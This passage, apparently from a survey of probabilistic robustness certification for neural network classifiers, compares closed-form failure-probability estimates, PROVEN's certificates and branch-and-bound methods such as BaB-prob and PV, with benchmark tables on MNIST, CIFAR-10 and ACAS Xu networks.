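where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A and measures the strongest curvature. The factor n has the same origin as in the curvature condition, since the squared length of the noise is about nσ². Averaging over noisy copies replaces λ with its excess over the mean eigenvalue, because the average margin already includes the mean effect of the curvature.

Han and colleagues compared both versions with 10,000-sample estimates for convolutional networks, ResNet-18 networks and transformers on four image datasets. The averaged version was the most accurate, and the gradient version was nearly as accurate. Errors grew with σ and were smaller for networks trained to have small gradients, which behave more linearly.

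The speedup over sampling depends on the hardware. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, sampling took 1 hour 41 minutes on a CPU, while the averaged version took 41 seconds and the gradient version took 8 seconds. On a GPU that processed the samples in batches, sampling took 35 seconds and the averaged version took 2 seconds.

These estimates suit Han and colleagues' purpose of finding fragile images and classes. They trained a small network to tell the most robust CIFAR-10 images from the least robust. It succeeded on 92% of test images when the groups were defined by the averaged estimate, but on only 58% when they were defined by the classifier's confidence. However, the comparison with sampling doesn't test how accurate the estimates are for rare failures, because 10,000 samples can hardly distinguish a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 from zero.

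### The exact mean and variance of a small network

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, part of the answer needs no approximation. Under Gaussian noise, each hidden neuron's value before the ReLU is Gaussian with some mean m and standard deviation s. The average of its output is then

mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The mean margin is the weighted sum of these averages, plus a constant. The variance is harder because it depends on every pair of neurons. Bibi and colleagues derived it in 2018 for a mean input of zero and a first layer without constants. Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, removed both restrictions. Their formula contains an infinite series, which they cut off after five terms.

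For deeper networks, they keep one ReLU layer and replace everything before and after it with linear functions. They tested this on LeNet with MNIST images, again using 10,000 samples per image as the reference. The table gives the average relative error over the ten class scores.

| σ | Mean | Variance, 2018 formula | Variance, 2020 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 20% | 2.5% |
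| 0.05 | 11% | 19% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 20% | 15% |

Alfadly and colleagues found that keeping an earlier ReLU layer makes the linearized network more accurate but takes more memory, so they kept a late one.

The formula for the mean is also useful in training. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, trained networks to classify correctly from their average scores under noise. They kept the first ReLU layer, so computing each average took only one extra pass through the network. This improved robustness about as much as adding 3 to 21 noisy copies of the training set.

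The mean and variance of the margin do not determine the failure probability. One can either treat the margin as Gaussian, which is another approximation, or use an inequality that holds for any distribution. For a true one-hidden-layer network, the inequality gives a guarantee. The exact mean can also be used in the Gaussian concentration bound, which requires the mean margin. Neither guarantee holds if the calculation relies on linearization.

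### The estimates on one small network

The 784-pixel network with two hidden neurons shows how much these methods' estimates can differ. Its margin is 2.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the averages of the two halves of the image. Both averages are zero for the clean image. The table uses independent Gaussian noise with σ = 9.8.

| Method | Failure probability | Guaranteed |
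|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.011% | – |
| Flat boundary at the nearest boundary point | 0.018% | No |
| Gradient near the clean image | 0 to 0.6% | No |
| Gradient averaged over the noise | 0.00002% | No |
| Exact mean and variance, margin treated as Gaussian | 0.0008% | No |
| Exact mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality | 5.1% | Yes |
| Exact mean, Gaussian concentration bound | 4.1% | Yes |

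The boundary-distance formula does best, and it overestimates the risk because this boundary bends away from the clean image. The gradient version is unstable because both neurons' inputs are exactly zero, where the ReLU bends. A tiny shift of the clean image can switch both neurons off, making the gradient and the estimated risk zero, or switch both on, making the estimate 0.6%.

The averaged version gives a probability more than 400 times too low. It replaces the two ReLUs with their average slope of one-half, which makes the margin 2.5 + x₂, so it counts a failure only when x₂ falls by at least 2.5. The prediction also fails when x₁ rises by 1.25 and x₂ falls by 1.25, which is far more likely. The averaged version misses such failures because the best linear fit is accurate for typical noise, and untypical noise causes the failures. The error is only 0.01 percentage points, so comparing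 the probabilities on the usual scale would not reveal it.

The guaranteed figures are loose at this σ, but the concentration bound improves quickly as the noise gets smaller. It certifies a failure probability of 0.0001 for σ up to 5.8, while PROVEN's linear bounds with a box around the pixels certify the same probability for σ up to 0.45.

### Can the assumptions be checked?

Weng and colleagues developed PROVEN partly in response to the boundary-distance formulas, which they considered unusable as certified metrics. They objected that nobody can verify flatness on a given network, and that the universal constants for uniform noise may be arbitrarily large or small. They raised a similar complaint about a theory that assumes a smooth generator makes images from Gaussian inputs, because its bounds depend on how fast the generated image can change with those inputs, which one cannot control.

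The complaint about universal constants, which are fixed numbers whose values aren't given in the theorem, is the easier one to answer. The Gaussian theorem has no such constants, and for a flat boundary and box noise, Hoeffding's inequality gives explicit ones.

The objection to flatness is much stronger. A guarantee needs only half of the flatness condition, namely that every input on the near side of the shifted plane keeps the prediction. But proving this is a worst-case verification problem over a region that extends about √n times as far from x₀ as the nearest adversarial example. PROVEN's lower function g_L in effect provides a verified plane to use instead, but it covers a smaller region, and the plane may lie much closer to x₀ than the true boundary does.

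Franceschi and colleagues point out that their results still hold if the flatness condition is met only with high probability. One could test this weaker condition on random inputs, but the same runs of the network would measure the failure probability directly.

The estimates predicted the behaviour of VGG-19 on full-size ImageNet photographs, whereas PROVEN's experiments used much smaller images, such as those of MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that assuming a nearly flat boundary is roughly right for such networks at failure probabilities of 1.5% and above. It is weaker evidence for rarer failures, where a small bend in the boundary can change the probability many times over. The estimates do not work for every network, since the two-class CIFAR-10 networks of Sutton and colleagues failed far more often than a flat boundary would allow. At 1.5%, about 7,000 noisy runs per image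 are enough to measure the failure probability to within 10% without assuming anything about the boundary. The formulas would save the most computation for very rare failures, but nobody has tested them on such failures.

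## How tight the closed-form certificates are

Most of the evidence about tightness on trained networks comes from PROVEN's own 2018 and 2019 experiments. At η = 0.0001, the certified noise level ranged from 1.02 to 3.5 times the worst-case radius. For most of the networks, a better tail inequality would barely have raised the certified noise level, because the linear bounds cause nearly all the looseness.

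### The reported noise levels

Weng and colleagues tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks (CNNs) and a small residual network with three residual blocks (ResNet-3). They trained some of the CNNs on adversarial examples. They computed the linear bounds with CROWN for the fully connected networks and with CNN-Cert for the others. The table gives ε for bounded noise, averaged over 10 test images for fully connected networks and 100 for CNNs. Brightness is scaled so that its full range is 1. "2×1024" means two layers of 1,024 neurons.

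| Network | Worst-case radius | ε at η = 0.0001 | ε at η = 0.95 | Gain at η = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×1024, ReLU | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 | 1.76 |
| MNIST 3×1024, ReLU | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 0.03601 | 1.47 |
| MNIST 4×1024, ReLU | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10 5×2048, ReLU | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 7×1024, ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 1.11 |
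| MNIST 2-layer CNN, ReLU | 0.04565 | 0.06367 | 0.07181 | 1.39 |
| MNIST 2-layer CNN, arctan | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 0.23028 | 3.50 |
| MNIST 2-layer CNN, tanh, adversarially trained | 0.12795 | 0.37451 | 1.26890 | 2.93 |
| MNIST ResNet-3, ReLU | 0.01751 | 0.01827 | 0.01881 | 1.04 |
| Tiny ImageNet 7-layer CNN, ReLU | 0.07245 | 0.07367 | 0.07370 | 1.02 |

In an 8-bit image, one brightness level is about 0.0039. The certified noise is therefore about 14 levels for the two-layer MNIST network but less than one level for both CIFAR-10 networks. Even so, a small gain over the worst-case radius can matter, because rounding to 8 bits moves a pixel by up to 0.00196, which is just above the average worst-case radius of the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network and just below its certified ε.

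The main results use only ten images, so Weng and colleagues repeated the calculation for some networks with 100 random selections of 10, 50 and 100 images. With 100 images, the average gain for the three-layer MNIST ReLU network was 45%, compared with 47% in the main results. It was 15% instead of 21% for the same architecture with tanh, and 18% instead of 16% for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. The larger samples therefore give similar results overall, but differences of a few percentage points between networks mean little.

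The certificates also appear to cover only one randomly chosen rival class per image. The worst-case radius, averaged over 100 images, is 0.0258 for the three-layer MNIST network and 0.0100 for the four-layer one. Zhang and colleagues obtained the same two values with CROWN for random rivals on these networks, but only 0.0211 and 0.0086 for the runner-up class. Certificates covering every rival would therefore have a smaller ε than the reported one.

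### Why the Gaussian results look better

The reported gains are larger for Gaussian noise, reaching 5.4 for the arctan CNN and 6.9 for the adversarially trained tanh CNN. This is mainly because the Gaussian noise is weaker for the same ε, since its standard deviation is a third of the box radius. At η = 0.0001, the Gaussian formula requires μ_L/‖a_L‖₂ to be at least 3.719σ, or 1.24ε if σ = ε/3, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 4.29ε.

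This comparison also helps settle how the noise level varied in the experiments. At η = 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality requires only 1.18ε, nearly the same as the Gaussian formula requires at η = 0.0001. The reported values for the arctan CNN agree closely, at 0.203 and 0.201. If the range of the bounded noise had grown with ε while σ stayed at a third of the worst-case radius, as the paper describes, the Gaussian value would have been about 0.23.

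The two kinds of noise must therefore have followed the same rule. The bounded-noise results are meaningful only if the noise grew with ε, so σ must have grown too, and the box must always have ended at 3σ. This rules out the more generous reading with a wider box, so the Gaussian results are guarantees only for noise cut off at three standard deviations.

### Separating the relaxation gap from the tail gap

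For a fixed linear score, raising the tolerated failure probability from 0.01% to 95% would multiply the ε from Hoeffding's inequality by 13.4. The same change raises ε by less than 1% for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. For the adversarially trained tanh CNN, where the tolerance matters most, ε grows only by a factor of 3.4, from 0.37 to 1.27. An ε of 1.27 exceeds the full brightness range, so it shows how the formula behaves but does not correspond to realistic noise.

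The small increases occur because g_L changes with the size of the box. At the certified ε, the distance μ_L/‖a_L‖₂ from the clean input to the plane where g_L is zero equals ε√(2 ln(1/η)). For the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, widening the box by less than 1%, from ε = 0.00264 to ε = 0.00265, reduces this distance from about 0.0113 to about 0.0008.

At a slightly larger ε, μ_L reaches zero. This is an upper limit on the ε that any tail formula can certify, as in the 784-pixel network with two hidden neurons. With symmetric noise, even the exact distribution of g_L cannot certify a failure probability below 50% at this ε.

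When μ_L is zero, the Gaussian formula gives a failure probability of exactly 50% for every σ, so the ε reported for 50% in the Gaussian results is the ceiling. The same ceiling applies to bounded noise because both calculations use the same linear bounds. The next table compares it with the ε that Hoeffding's inequality certifies at η = 0.0001.

| Network | Certified ε | Ceiling | Most that a better tail formula could add |
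|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet 7-layer CNN, ReLU | 0.07367 | 0.07371 | 0.1% |
| MNIST ResNet-3, ReLU | 0.01827 | 0.01884 | 3% |
| MNIST 2-layer CNN, ReLU | 0.06367 | 0.07256 | 14% |
| MNIST 2-layer CNN, sigmoid | 0.18777 | 0.24769 | 32% |
| MNIST 2-layer CNN, tanh | 0.09987 | 0.16626 | 66% |
| MNIST 2-layer CNN, arctan | 0.13114 | 0.24136 | 84% |
| MNIST 2-layer CNN, tanh, adversarially trained | 0.37451 | 1.43648 | 284% |

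The last column is an upper limit on the tail gap, and an actual formula would recover only part of it. For uniform noise, the sharper exponential bound replaces the factor of 4.29 in the test with 2.48. Based on interpolation between the reported values, this would raise the arctan CNN's ε by 28%, from 0.131 to about 0.168.

The ceiling also explains why the gains are so much smaller than those for a linear score. For a linear score with equal weights, Hoeffding's inequality certifies 6.5 times the worst-case radius for 784 inputs, 12.9 times for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image and 25.8 times for the 12,288 inputs of a Tiny ImageNet image. Yet the observed gains are smallest for some of the largest images. The five-layer CIFAR-10 network reaches its ceiling at about 1.16 times its worst-case radius, before cancellation can help much.

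### Why deeper networks gain less

Among fully connected MNIST networks with ReLUs, the gain falls from 76% with two layers to 47% with three and 34% with four. The trend is similar for tanh and arctan. Sigmoid networks are an exception, with gains of 18%, 24% and 22%.

Weng and colleagues conjecture that the linear bounds become looser and the variance increases in deeper networks. The conjecture about looser bounds fits the data well. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN's certified radii with the sizes of successful attacks, averaged over test images with random rival classes.

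| Network | Certified worst-case radius | Size of the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×1024 | 0.0335 | 0.129 | 3.9 |
| MNIST 4×1024 | 0.0100 | 0.130 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 5×2048 | 0.0021 | 0.0235 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 7×1024 | 0.0017 | 0.0218 | 12.9 |

The attack's size is an upper limit on the true worst-case radius, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. This limit is almost the same for the two MNIST networks, but the certified radius falls by a factor of 3.4 from the shallower network to the deeper one. This suggests that the two networks are about equally robust and that the bounds are much looser for the deeper one.

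The bounds loosen with depth because each layer's ranges depend on those of the layer before. Wider ranges make the linear bounds on the ReLUs less accurate, which widens the ranges in the next layer. Over several layers, a small increase in ε can therefore cause a large fall in μ_L. This would explain why μ_L falls so abruptly for the five-layer CIFAR-10 network.

The second part of the conjecture does not explain the smaller gains. Larger weights in g_L do increase the variance of its value under noise, but they also reduce the worst-case radius. Suppose μ_L falls at a constant rate κ as the box widens, starting from μ, while a_L stays fixed. The gain is then

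(κ + ‖a_L‖₁)/(κ + 4.29‖a_L‖₂).

The gain shrinks towards 1 as the relaxation loss κ grows. If all the weights grow in proportion instead, the gain moves towards its value for a fixed linear score, which is larger whenever the noise is spread over enough inputs. In such cases, greater variance alone would therefore increase the gain.

### A better relaxation helps twice

Weng and colleagues also calculated certificates for the same ReLU networks with Fast-Lin, whose bounds are usually looser than CROWN's.

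| Network | Fast-Lin: worst case | Fast-Lin: η = 0.0001 | CROWN: worst case | CROWN: η = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×1024 | 0.02904 | 0.03572 | 0.03158 | 0.05560 |
| MNIST 3×1024 | 0.02082 | 0.02253 | 0.02397 | 0.03524 |
| MNIST 4×1024 | 0.00796 | 0.00813 | 0.00962 | 0.01288 |
| CIFAR-10 5×2048 | 0.00183 | 0.00186 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 |

For the two-layer network, switching to CROWN raises the worst-case radius by 9% and the probabilistic certificate by 56%. For the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, it raises the worst-case radius by 25% and the probabilistic certificate by 42%. Weng and colleagues noted this pattern but did not explain it in detail.

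The shape of the lines may explain this. In the first layer, CROWN chooses a slope that makes the lower line touch the ReLU at the neuron's clean value, whereas Fast-Lin's lower line usually lies below the ReLU there. CROWN's first-layer lower lines therefore don't loosen the bound at the clean input, which helps keep μ_L high. The same slopes may also give g_L larger weights, but these matter less for independent noise than in the worst case.

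The gain also depends on the type of network. The two-layer tanh CNN gains a factor of 3.0, while the two-layer fully connected tanh network gains only 1.3. One likely reason is that a first-layer convolutional neuron depends on a small patch of the image. For a patch of k pixels, the box allows changes at most √k times as large as the typical effect of plus-or-minus noise, compared with up to 28 times for a neuron connected to all 784 pixels, so the convolutional neuron's range is less pessimistic. Tanh and arctan are nearly straight over a narrow range and fit closely between two lines, but a ReLU keeps its bend over any range that includes zero, however narrow. This would explain the ReLU CNN's smaller gain.

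### What the random-noise attacks measured

Weng and colleagues also attacked the networks with random noise, either uniform or Bernoulli, where Bernoulli noise corresponds to adding or subtracting ε at each pixel with equal probability. They used 100 correctly classified images per network and up to 300,000 noise draws per image, and they report misclassification rates of up to 100%.

The attack succeeds on an image if at least one draw changes the prediction, so these success rates are not failure probabilities. If the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one change in 300,000 draws is 95%. The attack can therefore succeed on nearly every image even if the network almost never fails under the same noise.

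Such attacks do not contradict the certificates either, because the certificates permit rare failures. At the certified limit of η = 0.0001, an image's prediction would change in about 30 of 300,000 draws. For the adversarially trained tanh CNN, plus-or-minus noise of size 0.30 changed the prediction at least once for 54 of the 100 images, although the average certified ε was 0.37. The certificate also appears to cover only one rival class, while a random attack can succeed by changing the prediction to any other class.

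The images on which the attack failed are more informative. For the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, plus-or-minus noise of size 0.03 never changed the prediction for 82 of the 100 images. If an image had a failure probability above 1 in 10,000, the chance of no change in 300,000 independent draws would be less than 1 in 10 trillion. So if Weng and colleagues used all 300,000 draws, these 82 images almost certainly meet the 99.99% standard at a noise level 11 times the average certified ε of 0.00264. The certificates could be even looser, because the images might tolerate more noise.

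The same comparison gives a smaller factor for the two-layer ReLU CNN on MNIST. Uniform noise of size 0.20, about three times the certified ε, never changed the prediction for 85 images. Plus-or-minus noise of the same size never changed it for 35.

Some of the other MNIST results are hard to interpret. For the three-layer arctan CNN, the success rate of uniform noise fell from 55% at size 0.20 to 24% at 0.25 and 7% at 0.30. Larger noise should normally cause more errors, so such a steep fall suggests a mistake in the experiment or in the labelling of the results. The CIFAR-10 rates and those for the adversarially trained networks stay level or rise as the noise grows.

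### Later measurements

No one appears to have independently recomputed PROVEN's certified noise levels. Wang and Tsiotras came closest when they implemented PROVEN themselves in 2025. However, they fixed the noise level and counted how many cases the method could certify at a 95% threshold, so their results cannot confirm the values of ε. Their results do support the effect of depth, since PROVEN's success rate also fell as they added layers. The largest image classifiers in their comparison were medium-sized CIFAR-100 networks.

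*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses random samples to tighten the linear bounds themselves, which are the larger source of looseness in PROVEN's results. Its guarantees are probabilistic in a different sense from PROVEN's because they depend on the samples.

There also seem to be no published measurements of PROVEN's closed-form certificates on transformers or on classifiers for full-size ImageNet images. The results for small networks give little reason to expect large gains on either. More input coordinates would help the noise cancel, but if the linear bounds are of the same kind, additional layers would probably bring the ceiling close to the worst-case radius.

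## Tighter guaranteed bounds at higher cost

PROVEN replaces a network with one linear function over the whole range of the noise, and most of the looseness in its bounds comes from this step. Other methods reduce this looseness by dividing the problem into parts in which the network is linear or nearly so. They bound the probability of failure within each part and add up the bounds. With enough parts, the total can get arbitrarily close to the true failure probability, but the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons or input coordinates.

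### Splitting neurons

A ReLU loosens the linear bounds only while the sign of its input y is undetermined. In BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras therefore divide the noisy inputs into branches, each of which fixes the signs of certain neurons' inputs. "BaB" stands for branch and bound, a standard technique in worst-case verification. For a single rival class, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Compute linear bounds on the margin and on every neuron over the whole range of the noise. They give a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the prediction holds.
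2. Take the branch whose two limits are furthest apart (at the start there is only one branch) and choose a neuron in it whose sign is still open. Split the branch into one where y ≥ 0 and one where y < 0.
3. Recompute the linear bounds for each new branch, treating the neuron's ReLU as exactly linear.
4. Bound the probability that the input lies in the branch and the prediction holds. The lower limit is the probability that g_L is positive and the linear bounds guarantee the required sign of every split neuron. The upper limit is the probability that g_U is positive and the linear bounds allow all of those signs.
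5. Add up the limits over all branches. If the lower total is at least 1 − η, the failure probability is at most η. If the upper total is below 1 − η, the failure probability is above η. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The algorithm can therefore also prove that a prediction is unreliable, which the closed-form version of PROVEN cannot do. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the algorithm always reaches a correct answer for ReLU networks. Once it has split every open neuron, the network is linear in each branch and the two limits are equal. But k open neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ branches, so the proof does not guarantee that the algorithm finishes quickly.

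Splitting tightens the bound for the earlier two-input network, whose margin is 2.5 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Under uniform noise between −1.5 and 1.5, its true failure probability is 1.04%, and the best single linear function in the earlier table gave an upper bound of 5.6%. Splitting the second neuron creates two branches. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is at least 2.5, so the prediction never fails. In the other branch, the margin is at least 2.5 − x₁ + x₂, which is zero or negative with probability 1.39%. One split therefore lowers the upper bound from 5.6% to 1.39%, which proves that the failure probability is below 2%. Splitting the first neuron as well gives the exact value.

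In worst-case verification, a split alone may not tighten the bounds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes this to linear bound propagation treating each neuron separately, without passing the sign condition on to the others. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, builds the condition into the linear bounds through adjustable multipliers. BaB-prob benefits from a split even without such an extension, because the sign conditions also enter the probability in step 4. Splitting the first neuron of the example instead of the second leaves the second neuron's range unchanged. The failure bounds of the two branches then add up to 3.7%, compared with 33% if the sign conditions were ignored.

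That is still well above the 1.39% from splitting the second neuron, so the choice of neuron matters. Wang and Tsiotras tested two rules for choosing it. BaB-prob-ordered starts with the earliest layer. When it reaches a neuron, all the ReLUs before it are already linear within the branch, so the neuron's sign is known for every input. For a neuron in a later layer, the linear bounds may not determine the sign for some inputs, which can leave a gap between the two limits. Wang and Tsiotras call the probability of such inputs the neuron's uncertainty level.

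The second rule, BaB+BaBSR-prob, estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound on the margin and splits the neuron with the highest estimate among those whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01. This works better for convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in one layer, too many to split in order. On these networks, it needed a hundredth as many splits as the first rule in the best case.

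### Splitting the input space

Boetius and colleagues divide the inputs instead of the neurons. Their algorithm, PV, starts with one box containing all possible inputs and uses CROWN to bound the margin in it. If the lower bound is positive, the prediction holds throughout the box, and if the upper bound is negative, it fails throughout. Otherwise, the algorithm halves the box along one coordinate and repeats the process on each half. The total probability of the failing boxes is a lower limit on the failure probability, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper limit. Both limits are valid no matter when the algorithm stops.

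This method needs no sampling. If the coordinates are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides, which has a closed form for most common distributions. Boxes may extend to infinity, so Gaussian noise doesn't have to be truncated. The algorithm cuts such a box at ever larger distances until the undecided remainder has a negligible probability. The proof that PV always finds an answer assumes that the margin has zero probability of being exactly zero. Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, so the guarantee strictly applies only to the algorithm, not to the program that runs it.

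PV works well with few inputs. On a fairness benchmark with two or three inputs, its median running time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the older tool FairSquare on the cases that both solved. Boetius and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from US census data, with one to eight inputs, and PV solved seven of its eight cases within an hour.

The number of boxes grows too quickly with the number of inputs. Halving each of five coordinates once gives 32 boxes, but halving each pixel of an MNIST image once would give about 10²³⁶. Even with two inputs, boxes fit a slanted decision boundary poorly. Cutting the square in the two-input example into 64 equal boxes leaves two that contain both safe and failing points, which gives an upper bound of 3.1%, while two neuron splits give the exact answer.

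Li and colleagues try to place the cuts better. They run the network on random inputs, keep mostly those whose outputs lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fit a regression tree to them. A regression tree predicts a value by repeatedly splitting the inputs at a threshold on one coordinate, so its leaves are boxes. CROWN then checks each box, and the algorithm subdivides the undecided box with the highest probability. Li and colleagues call the resulting boxes probabilistic hulls. The random inputs affect only where the cuts fall, so the limits hold with certainty.

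They tested the method on nine networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs. After 47 to 386 seconds of parallel computation, the method's lower and upper limits on the probability of safe behaviour were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart. ProbStar, which tracks sets of inputs symbolically through a ReLU network, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points. For network 1-6, the new method gave a guaranteed lower limit of 98.47% on the probability of safe behaviour, and ProbStar gave a guaranteed upper limit of 99.72%. Combining these limits places the probability of unsafe behaviour between 0.28% and 1.53%, a narrower range than either method gave alone.

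Li and colleagues also report that branch and bound exceeded the two-hour limit on all nine networks. This does not contradict the 21-second average that Boetius and colleagues reported for ACAS Xu, because they tested a different property and used a different splitting rule. They usually choose the side of a box to split by its estimated benefit, whereas the version in the newer comparison always halves the longest side.

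The number of inputs still affects the new method. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, its lower and upper bounds were 8 to 65 percentage points apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially.

### The 2025 comparison

Wang and Tsiotras compared PROVEN, PV and both versions of BaB-prob on the same problems. They tested whether the predicted class stays ahead of one randomly chosen rival class with a probability of at least 95% (η = 0.05). For each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network, they used 30 correctly classified training images. Every method had 120 seconds per case on a computer with an RTX 4090 GPU.

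The noise was Gaussian, with a "99.7%-confidence ball" of radius 0.02 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, σ is about 0.0007 per pixel if the radius is a Euclidean length, or about 0.0043 if it is the largest change to any pixel. Either way, the noise is about one brightness level or less.

The table gives the share of cases that each method decided. "10×1024" means ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

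| Network or benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV (splits inputs) | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×256 | 784 | 70% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST 10×256 | 784 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 96.7% | 63.3% |
| MNIST 10×1024 | 784 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56.7% | 20% |
| MNIST 2-layer CNN, 64 channels | 784 | 36.7% | 0% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10 10×1024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43.3% | 100% | 83.3% |
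| CIFAR-10 4-layer CNN, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3.3% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100, medium-sized networks | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |

PROVEN was by far the fastest, averaging 0.01 to 0.05 seconds for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. BaB-prob-ordered averaged 0.25 seconds on the smallest fully connected MNIST network and 65 seconds on the largest, including the cases where it ran out of time.

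For Gaussian noise, PROVEN does not need a tail inequality, so it missed cases mostly because of the relaxation gap. The extra computation closed much of this gap for the fully connected networks. With ten layers of 256 neurons, the number of decided MNIST cases rose from 5 to 29 out of 30. The gain was much smaller for the CIFAR-100 networks, where the better version of BaB-prob decided only eight percentage points more cases than PROVEN. Larger CIFAR-100 models did not fit into the graphics card's memory.

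Input splitting did best on ACAS Xu and on a benchmark with four inputs, but it did not do best on every problem with few inputs. On a set of control tasks with two to five inputs, PV decided 91.7% of the cases, while both versions of BaB-prob decided all of them.

The comparison supports only limited conclusions about PROVEN. Wang and Tsiotras tested their own version of it and used a fairly lenient tolerance of η = 5%. They truncated the Gaussian noise to a region containing 99.7% of its probability, so a certificate for ordinary Gaussian noise must add as much as 0.3 percentage points to the failure probability. This matters little at η = 5% but rules out any certificate at η = 0.0001. They also used only 30 images per network, so a difference of 3.3 percentage points is a single image.

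### Sampling inside BaB-prob

In theory, BaB-prob needs no sampling, but after a split, step 4 requires the probability that several linear functions of the noise satisfy their conditions at once, which generally has no closed form. Wang and Tsiotras estimated each of these probabilities from 100,000 random draws. The draws only pass through linear functions, so they take much less computation than runs of the network. Because of the sampling, the resulting certificates hold only with a certain confidence, which Wang and Tsiotras calculated with Bernstein's inequality, a tail inequality that takes the variance into account. This confidence exceeded 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the decided cases.

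These confidence values are not strictly guaranteed. The calculation applies to a fixed set of branches, but the algorithm checks its estimates after every split and stops as soon as they are good enough. Repeated checks make it more likely that an unlucky sample ends the search too early. Dividing δ among the checks could correct for this.

Wang and Tsiotras also use estimated variances in the formula instead of the true ones, which can overstate the confidence. Suppose there is only one branch, its failure probability is just above 0.0001, and none of the 100,000 draws fails. The probability of this is about 0.000045, but the formula gives only 0.0000003 because the estimated variance is zero. The error should be harmless at a tolerance of 5%, because 100,000 draws are enough to estimate a probability near 5% very precisely, but it would matter if the same procedure were used to certify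 that failures are rare.

### Bounds on the whole output distribution

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a network's output is at most y, for every y. If the output is the margin against a rival class, this probability at y = 0 is the failure probability against that rival.

A ReLU network divides the input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and is linear within each one. The part of a polytope where the output is at most y is also a polytope. One can cut it into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and integrate the noise density over each. If the density is piecewise polynomial, these integrals have exact formulas, and their sum is the exact probability that the output is at most y. For other densities, Kofnov and colleagues bound the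 density above and below with piecewise constant functions, whose integrals give upper and lower bounds on the probability.

To handle functions such as tanh, Kofnov and colleagues first enclose each function between two piecewise-linear ones, which ReLUs can reproduce. This gives one ReLU network that is never below the original and one that is never above it. PROVEN uses a single line on each side, whereas this method can add segments until the two networks are as close as desired. Kofnov and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true distribution wherever that distribution has no jump.

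They tested the method on small networks with one to three random inputs. For a network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons that predicts the progression of diabetes, the average distance between the limits was 0.013. On two other small datasets, the averages ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076. They also estimated each distribution from 100 million random samples for comparison. In one group of tests on the Iris flower dataset, an average of 1,093 of the 8,000 estimated points fell outside the guaranteed limits, which shows how narrow the limits can be where the distribution is nearly flat.

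The method applies only to bounded noise, so one has to truncate Gaussian noise first. It also becomes impractical for images, because the number of polytopes can grow roughly as the width of the network raised to the power nL, where n is the input dimension (784 for an MNIST image) and L is the number of layers.

### Noise that is only partly known

All of these calculations require a known noise distribution. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) presents a method that requires only limits on the distribution. The method describes each input coordinate by an interval belief structure, which is a list of intervals, each with a lower and an upper limit on its probability. A copula is a function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions.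 The method uses a lower and an upper limit on the copula, so it also covers noise for which the dependence between coordinates is uncertain.

Suppose, for example, that each of two coordinates falls by ε with probability 1/2 and rises by ε otherwise, and that the prediction fails only if both fall. If the coordinates are independent, the failure probability is 1/4. If nothing is known about their dependence, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1/2, so the guaranteed bound is 1/2. If measurements of the noise show that the coordinates fall together at most 30% of the time, the bound drops to 0.3.

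Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues carry these limits through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, they combine every interval of one variable with every interval of the others and use the copula limits to calculate limits on the probability of each combination. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so they merge the intervals that could contribute to this zero. At the output, they obtain limits on the failure probability that hold for every noise distribution consistent with the starting information.

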